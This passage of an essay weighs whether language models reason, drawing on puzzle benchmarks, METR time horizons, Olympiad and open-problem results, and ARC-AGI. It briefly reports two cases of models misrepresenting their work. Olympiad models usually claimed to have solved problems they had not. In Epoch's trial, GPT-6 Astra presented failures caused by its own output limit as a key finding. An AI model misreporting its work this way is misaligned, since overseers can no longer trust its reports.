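- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

They mainly compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode and DeepSeek-R1, with versions of the same models that answer without a long chain of thought. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a program checked every move.

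On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds solved almost none. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size where they began to fail. They then wrote shorter ones, although they were well below their output limit.

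In two of the puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues then put the complete solution method in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Following a method should be much easier than finding one, so this looked like the most damaging result.

### The replies

Alex Lawsen replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which the language model Claude Opus wrote. He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had included such cases and counted them as failures. They dropped them, but noted that models were already failing with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. That puzzle is small. By the formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), three pairs and a boat allow only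 128 arrangements, and many of those break the rules.

Even this failure did not extend to every model of the time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable cases. It had little trouble with three pairs, and it also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. The 100-pair case is long but easy to plan, because one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the shortest solutions take 9 and 11 crossings. So the difficulty in River Crossing came from finding a plan and had little to do with length.

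Lawsen also blamed limits on output. Models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and he estimated that a Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. A limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for about 12 disks. But he acknowledged that most models failed before nine disks. He suggested that they ended their answers before reaching the limit, and cited an output in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short.

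That may explain some failures, but not the ones where a model makes an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues found that in the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first error typically came around move 40. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, and it still began to fail at around eight disks.

When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that they could produce the method, but it is weaker evidence that they understood it, because the program is a standard textbook exercise they had probably seen many times.

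So the River Crossing results for six or more pairs do not hold up, and the output limit matters only for the largest towers. But the models of early 2025 did fail at around eight disks, and giving them the written-out method did not help.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes *n* moves with probability *p*ⁿ. A tower of *d* disks needs at least 2ᵈ − 1 moves, which gives these chances of success:

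| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, and so roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one size would succeed about 81% of the time with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% as further disks are added. On a graph this looks like a collapse, even though the model is just as accurate on each move as before.

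Compounding errors also make it less surprising that supplying the method did not help much. If a model already knows the method and fails because it makes mistakes carrying it out, putting the method in the prompt should make little difference.

However, a constant error rate does not fit all of Apple's data. If half the attempts at eight disks went wrong by move 40, only about 58% of attempts at five disks would get through all 31 moves at the same error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks nearly every time. It also tended to fail after move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. Its moves evidently became less accurate as the puzzle grew, so compounding errors explain only part of the collapse.

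### Following a plan for thousands of steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution (carrying out a plan) separately from planning. They gave models a list of many common words, each with a number. They then supplied words one at a time, and the model had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total, which required no planning or factual knowledge.

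Nearly all the models got the first step right but soon made errors. Without a chain of thought, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although smaller ones were already almost perfect on a single step.

The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, perhaps because a system trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. (This can't explain the first wrong move in a Tower of Hanoi, since no error comes before it.)

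Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used compounding to argue in a 2023 talk that language models which write one token at a time are "doomed". Sinha and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from similar assumptions. The number of steps a model can complete with probability *s* is about

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and with 99.99%, 6,931. An improvement that barely changes the score on a single-step test can therefore make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

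In their last experiment, they asked reasoning models to add up as many numbers as possible in one answer while staying at least 80% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 2,176. If each model's error rate was constant, Gemini's accuracy per step was about 99.8% and GPT-5's about 99.99%. It would be odd to conclude from such a small difference that GPT-5 understands addition and Gemini does not.

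A skeptic can answer that adding numbers from a list is very simple, and Sinha and colleagues agree that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Unreliable execution is also a serious fault in itself. The linguist Tal Linzen, whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". But these execution errors are poor evidence that a model does not understand the algorithm.

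### Small models in a closed world

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence for the skeptics. Nobody outside a leading company knows exactly what its models have trained on, so Zhao and colleagues trained their own from scratch on short strings of letters. The models learned two operations. One shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA.

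The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write out the step between them. They were right every time on combinations from their training. Zhao and colleagues then held back one combination, moving the first letter to the end twice, and trained the models on the other three. The models got 0.01% of the held-back problems right, although they had practiced both operations. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often by adding or dropping letters to produce four.

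The failures were easy to repair. A model quickly learned the missing kind of problem when about 1.5 in every 10,000 further training examples were of that kind. A skeptic can fairly say that a system with a general grasp of the operations would not have needed those examples.

Zhao and colleagues think the result applies to large models too. They found the same pattern in models of up to 3 billion weights, and in two existing models of 8 and 14 billion weights that they trained further on the letter problems. They also prove an upper limit on how far a model's expected test error can exceed its training error, and this limit rises with the difference between the training and test distributions. But the theorem sets no minimum error. When every test problem is of a kind missing from training, the theorem is consistent with any result from a perfect score to total failure.

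The experiments resemble Marcus's network that saw only even numbers. Every training problem in the main test included the cipher at least once, so the models had no evidence that a problem could omit it. A large model has seen a huge variety of procedures combined in many ways, and as with CLIP and drawings, it can learn from that variety what it couldn't learn from a narrow training set. Developers also train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, whereas Zhao's models only imitated worked examples. The experiments show that a written chain of thought does not guarantee a general method, but they don't show which problems lie outside a leading model's training or how badly it will do on them.

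### Newer models and longer tasks

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong". He blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 on do not have the problem. That is plausible, given how far GPT-5 had already got with Sinha's sums. But OpenAI makes these models and the article reports no scores, so an independent run of Apple's puzzles would be much better evidence. Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit them.

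The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has a different explanation. He thinks Apple found the models' "inference horizon", the point beyond which they can no longer follow steps as they learned to in training. He accepts that newer models have extended this limit, but thinks they have mostly done so by absorbing more examples rather than learning the algorithm. If he is right, future models will keep extending the limit but never remove it.

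The most widely used measure of this limit comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software. They gave the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that can run code and use other tools on their own, and fitted a curve showing how the success rate falls as the human time rises. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. It was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

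Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that failed Apple's puzzles, had a horizon of about 55 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that progress was still rapid but was becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that they had added tasks that take people far longer, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The failures of the early 2025 models were therefore not caused by a fixed limit on the length of task that language models can do.

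A 12-hour horizon does not mean a model can replace an employee for 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, so the human times are closer to a new hire's or freelancer's than to those of someone who already knows the project.

A model can also fail often on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon is 55 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 20 minutes at 80%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the idea that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. The risk of failure would then compound, making the 80% horizon ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude, that would be about 18 minutes, close to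 METR's figure. By the same rule, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under four hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes.

The threshold also doesn't distinguish a model that succeeds on half its attempts at every task from one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. The second model is closer to what skeptics have in mind, because it lacks some ability, whereas the first needs to be more reliable.

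The exact horizons are uncertain. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because few of the tasks were long enough to challenge it. The trend is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases in human time.

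Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, which makes them easier to train for. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

Everyday work also seems harder than the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October 2026, but much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

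## How do models do on problems written after their training ended?

Kambhampati suspects that newer models solve longer puzzles mainly because they were trained on more examples. Problems written after a model's training cutoff are a better test of this than old puzzles, whose solutions have been online for years.

Test questions usually get into training data by accident, because developers collect text from much of the web, where people post contest problems and worked solutions within hours of a contest. Developers can search the data for long strings that match a test question and delete them, but this misses translations and rewordings, and outsiders rarely have access to the data. Testing models on questions written after their training ended removes the need to check the data.

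New problems differ in how much they resemble older ones. A contest problem written last week may be of a type that students have practiced for decades. ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to use rules that nobody has seen before. Nobody knows the answer to an open research problem, so no document can contain it.

### Sorting problems by date

In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the engineer Horace He gave it 20 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If a problem's age made no difference, the chance that all ten successes would fall on the older problems would be about 1 in 185,000.

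Manley Roberts and colleagues made a larger comparison the same year. GPT-4 did better on problems from before the cutoff when they appeared more often on GitHub, where programmers share code. This relationship disappeared for later problems, as we would expect if copies on GitHub had helped the model with the older ones.

Scores could also drop after the cutoff because newer problems are harder. To check for this, LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues released in 2024, tests many models on problems sorted by month of publication. Harder problems would lower every model's score at the same time. But a coding model from DeepSeek did much worse on problems published after August 2023, shortly before its release, while other models' scores stayed fairly steady.

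Contamination had inflated some scores, and GPT-4's failure on ten easy problems fit the skeptics' forecast well. But in September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 new problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11.

### The Olympiads

Results on mathematics contests are similar. MathArena, a project based at ETH Zurich, tests models on new contests as soon as they appear. In March 2025 its judges graded several reasoning models on the US Olympiad, which requires full proofs, and the best model averaged about 2 points out of 42. The models skipped steps and made unjustified assumptions, yet usually claimed to have solved the problem. They did far better on contests that require only a numerical answer, so skeptics could reasonably conclude that they had learned to reach answers without learning to reason.

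In July, MathArena tested publicly available models on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best scored 31%, too low for a bronze medal. Days later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had scored 35 out of 42 (83%), enough for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, and three former medalists marked OpenAI's. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limits.

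In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, the mathematician Vatter describes two models that solved the first five problems, failed the "brutal" sixth and tied for 27th place with 46 students, nearly all of whom had also failed it. He adds that the same models often make mistakes in basic logic, which is unlike anything he sees in his students.

MathArena scored GPT-5.4 at about 95% on the 2026 US Olympiad. In one year, the best public score on new problems of this type rose from very poor to nearly perfect.

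Models may still draw on memory in a new contest, because its problems may have near copies online. In 2025 the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos found close versions of several problems from that year's AIME, a short-answer contest that leads to the US Olympiad. One problem asks for the sum of all bases *b* > 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b* these numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. Since 9(*b* + 7) − (9*b* + 7) = 56, *b* + 7 must divide 56, so *b* is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70. Anyone who has seen this method used with other numbers needs only arithmetic. Near copies are less likely to explain success on a whole set of Olympiad proofs, but outsiders cannot rule them out.

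Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a stricter test from February 2026, called First Proof. Mathematicians chose ten research questions whose answers they had found but not published, and gave entrants a week to solve them with their models. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

### Problems that nobody had solved

In 1946, Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem: how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a suitably scaled square grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that AI disproved the conjecture in May 2026.

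Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* attributes that disproof to OpenAI and also describes a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture implies that if a polynomial function stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, it never sends two points to the same place. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes Claude, posted a function in three dimensions that breaks this rule. It fits in a single social media post, and checking it takes only some derivatives and a few substitutions.

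In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One is a version of a familiar puzzle about parties. Among any six people, either three all know one another or three are all strangers, while a group of five can avoid both. Suppose there are *k* possible relationships instead of two. How large must the party be to guarantee that three people all have the same relationship to one another? OpenAI proved that this number grows faster than exponentially in *k*. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had worked on the problem himself, writes in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that he hadn't necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

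A much larger release followed in October, with 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes the reports. Mathematicians can't read hundreds of new proofs quickly, so they rely increasingly on Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step in a proof follows from earlier ones.

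Such a check can still mislead if the code proves something other than the advertised theorem. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came with a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres cites a paper showing that the two do not correspond, so the Lean check does not verify the written argument. In November, many of the October results had not yet undergone the strictest tests. But the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that so far nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one have needed retraction.

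### The Riemann hypothesis and the exotic sphere

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below *n*, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than √*n*. For example, there are 50,847,534 primes below one billion, and the estimate is off by about 1,700, well below √*n*, which is about 31,600.

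The Riemann hypothesis is that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from some trivial cases. An unreleased version of Claude raised the share of these zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not expect the same techniques to fully prove the hypothesis. By October, AI had proved that every one of these zeros lies within 3/8 of the line.

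Alpöge released a full proof, made with Claude, on November 20, 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, the argument needed a long chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI made a related announcement, to November 16.

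The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. The communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, confirmed it within a day. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, and the proof passed several separately written checkers.

On December 4 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space that can be continuously deformed into the four-dimensional sphere can also be deformed into it smoothly, without creases or corners. OpenAI found an "exotic" sphere for which this is impossible, and Lean accepted the proof. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the six papers also claim that infinitely many such spheres exist, but the theorem Lean checked concerns only one.

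People had already done much of the groundwork for this result. OpenAI gave two proofs, one of which follows a program that Kim Morrison developed with two other mathematicians, using tools they call lasagna modules. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison describes the result with delight and notes that the Lean proof covers the other proof, so she has started a project to check the one based on her program.

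### Marcus's reply

Two days after the Riemann result was announced, Gary Marcus called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought people had misread it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that current AI could not have done it alone. He says that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months, and that general intelligence would not have needed him.

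Marcus also notes that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean, a hand-built system of symbols and rules, and on Mathlib, which holds over two million lines of mathematics that hundreds or thousands of people wrote over many years. Neither tool would help much in biology, business or robotics. Most importantly, a computer can verify a mathematical proof but usually cannot verify a diagnosis or a business plan. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. He compares the result to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which did not lead to much outside chess.

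He adds that the proof is 250,000 pages long, but Alpöge admitted the next day that this figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. He also says the proof has so far produced no new techniques or general lessons, whereas Alpöge describes some of its ideas as new. Alpöge works for Anthropic and is hardly neutral, but few others have had time to judge.

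The point about human guidance is right for the Riemann hypothesis but not for most of the year's results. Most of the 377 results in October came from one prompt each. The Oxford computer scientist Goldberg writes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that models had solved difficult problems from single prompts, including some she had failed to solve herself. In such a prompt, the user names the problem, perhaps suggests a starting point, and tells the model to keep trying and check its work.

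We can learn little about how reliable the models are from 377 successes without knowing how many prompts failed. But even a low success rate would not make the successes lucky guesses, as it might on a multiple-choice test, because a model would not produce a long valid proof by chance. However much Alpöge guided Claude, he could not have given it the answer, because he did not know it.

The point about verification is stronger. A model that gets each step of a proof right 99% of the time has about a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If a checker catches every bad step and the model can try again, it needs only about 1,010 attempts on average to finish all 1,000 steps. A reliable checker can therefore let an unreliable model complete tasks it would almost never complete alone, but few fields have a checker as good as Lean.

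However, a checker only rejects bad steps and can't suggest good ones, and the gold medals of 2025 show that models can write hard proofs in ordinary language. The comparison with Deep Blue is also strained, because engineers built Deep Blue only to play chess. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that many of the advances up to May came from systems based on general-purpose models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, without special training in mathematics.

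### What Gowers thinks is missing

Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, wrote his assessment in August, before the Riemann proof. He noticed that nearly all the most famous AI results were examples or counterexamples, though models could also prove difficult general statements. He doubted that they were especially good at finding counterexamples. They can draw on a great deal of mathematics and work very fast, so they do well on problems where the best method is to try many fairly standard ideas until one works. Experts often told him that a solution had amazed them at first, but that when they looked more closely, they saw that a specialist with the right hint could have found it.

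Gowers found that models lacked a "nose" for which approaches are worth pursuing. A proof that takes 20 decisions with ten options each has 10²⁰ possible paths, too many for any computer to explore. A mathematician who can dismiss all but two options each time has about a million left. When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but not after it had happened five times without progress. He suggests that models have trouble learning to judge approaches because published proofs leave out the dead ends.

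If he is right, the August models combined known methods in ways that nobody had tried. This is more than looking up stored answers, though it isn't quite how mathematicians reason. Even if it is interpolation between existing proofs, as a skeptic could say, it settled questions that people had failed to answer for decades, which makes interpolation much more powerful than the skeptics assumed.

The Riemann proof partly fits his account. Alpöge chose the direction, which is where a good sense of which ideas are promising matters most. But the result is a proof rather than a counterexample, and Claude's suggestion about the theta lifts looks like more than trying standard ideas. Gowers said he would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line. The solution used a method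 unlike anything he had considered, and others quickly adopted it. Nobody can yet tell whether the Riemann proof meets this standard. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### Ordinary research work

If Marcus is right about verification, models should do worse on work that only a person can judge. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another, where 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

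*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that call for judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart.

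*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models did not pass in November either, with none of six meeting the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their scores on Epoch's benchmark index are about the same. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

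This supports Marcus on verification, and the trouble with picking out what matters resembles the missing nose that Gowers described. But it doesn't fit the skeptics' original forecast well. They expected models to handle familiar work and fail on new problems, yet drawing a clear chart is familiar work and the four-dimensional exotic sphere is a very new problem. How well a task can be defined and checked seems to predict success better than how new it is.

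Models are also improving, from a low level, at work that can't be checked automatically. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a freelance project, such as an animation or an architectural drawing, well enough for a paying client. When the test came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Epoch has dropped a basic chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try and staff now use AI for part of that work.

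## What have the ARC-AGI puzzles shown about learning unfamiliar rules?

Mathematicians can often prove a new theorem with familiar methods, and Gowers thinks most of the famous AI results came about that way. The ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be harder to solve with familiar methods. Each puzzle has its own rule, which involves almost no background knowledge and which the solver has to work out from a few examples.

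François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first set in 2019 together with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because engineers can produce skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined a system's intelligence instead as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". In simplified form, it is the average over many tasks of

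(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Suppose two people with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000. By this definition, the first is more intelligent, at least at chess. Chollet defined the formula's terms using the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for computing scores.

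### A puzzle about enclosed spaces

In one public puzzle, the input is a black grid with some green lines. In the output, every black area enclosed by green lines has turned yellow. The solver sees several pairs of inputs and outputs, then has to produce the output for a new input.

A language model usually receives the grids as digits, with 0 for black, 3 for green and 4 for yellow. In a small green ring, the enclosed black cell turns yellow, so the rows 333, 303 and 333 become 333, 343 and 333. At the bottom edge of a larger black area, a horseshoe with rows 333, 303 and 303 does not change, because its middle is open at the bottom.

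A solver might guess that a black cell turns yellow if it has green on its left and right. This rule works for the ring but wrongly fills the horseshoe. If all the examples were rings, this rule would fit them as well as the correct one.

Chollet limited the puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, which people acquire very early in life. It includes the ideas that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another. The official test puzzles are secret and their rules differ, so a lookup table of old puzzles should be of little use.

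### From 0% to 91%

OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020. GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024, although OpenAI was by then using far more data and computing power. Programs built specially for the puzzles did better. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests and an annual contest. The winning program tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights on a puzzle's own examples before answering, helped raise the best contest score to 53.5% by 2024.

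In December 2024, Chollet announced that an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The skeptics were partly right about this first version. They had said that more data and larger networks would not be enough, and this was true of models that answered without a chain of thought. The foundation says the latest such models still did poorly in March 2026. But skeptics who expected every neural network that learned from text to fail were wrong about o3, which was such a network with further training in reasoning.

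The second version, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but uses rules with several steps, or symbols whose meaning the solver must infer from the examples. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. The o3 model that OpenAI released to the public the next month scored about 3%. As a skeptic would expect, o3's earlier success did not carry over to harder puzzles of the same kind.

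The winning score in the 2025 contest was 24.03%. In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams also passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms that Chen's score comes from hidden puzzles.

Contest systems have to run without internet access on limited hardware, so teams cannot use the leading commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard using an open model. Several copies of the model independently write programs to turn the example inputs into the example outputs, and test them. Another copy then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Testing on the examples exposes many wrong rules, but not those that happen to fit every example.

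### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell's research group had built ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles, to check whether solvers grasp the idea behind a puzzle. It covers 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, or same and different. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked models, including o3, for the output grid and the rule in words. They judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fit the examples, or wrong.

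When the grids were given as text, with a number for each color, the best models gave about as many correct answers as people did. But the models' rules were often shortcuts, and they expressed the intended idea much less often than people's rules did. This might happen in a puzzle whose intended rule is to keep the largest shape. If the largest shape in each example also has the highest color number, "keep the highest number" fits too. A model reading digits could easily come up with that rule, but a person looking at colored squares would never think of it.

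When the models received the grids as images instead of text, their accuracy fell sharply, yet a substantial share of their rules were still the intended ones. They often found the right rule but failed to apply it correctly to the grid. Accuracy alone therefore overstated how well the models could abstract when the grids were text and understated it when they were images.

This is some of the best evidence for the skeptics' diagnosis, because it doesn't depend on the models getting anything wrong. But a model's stated rule may not have produced its answer. An unintended rule is also not necessarily a mistake, as Buckner argued about image features. It matters mainly if it fails on further examples, such as a puzzle in which the largest shape has a low number. The models are from 2025, and ConceptARC's findings may not apply to today's leading models.

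### Practice on similar puzzles

Another objection is that developers train their models on puzzles like those in the test. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers can get around the secrecy. A developer has a model invent new puzzles and solve them, uses a program to check the solutions, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, the model will have practiced on puzzles similar to most of the secret ones.

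The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or say which color each digit stood for, but the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the puzzles' actual colors. The model had evidently seen ARC data, though this doesn't show how much it had practiced. OpenAI had also told Chollet that o3's training included 75% of the public training puzzles.

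Practice can raise scores. The 2025 contest winner was a small model trained on artificial puzzles. In 2026, according to Faisal, a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A network that small cannot contain much general knowledge, so a good part of the test evidently doesn't require it.

In Chollet's formula, practice adds to the experience in the denominator and makes generalizing less difficult. A score of 91% after a million similar puzzles therefore indicates less intelligence than the same score after three. Most people need no special practice, so by this measure they still learn these rules more efficiently than systems that do.

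But the skeptics' prediction was about new inputs, and even after practice, a system still has to work out a secret puzzle's rule from the examples. As with CLIP and drawings, broad training seems to have enabled networks to handle a kind of problem that they previously could not. The skeptics' best remaining argument is that each new kind of problem will need its own round of practice.

### Games without instructions

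The third version, launched in March 2026, is partly a response to that argument. It replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The designers kept the secret games quite different from the 25 public ones to make practice less useful. As a practical test, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

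The foundation compares the number of actions an AI takes with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)².

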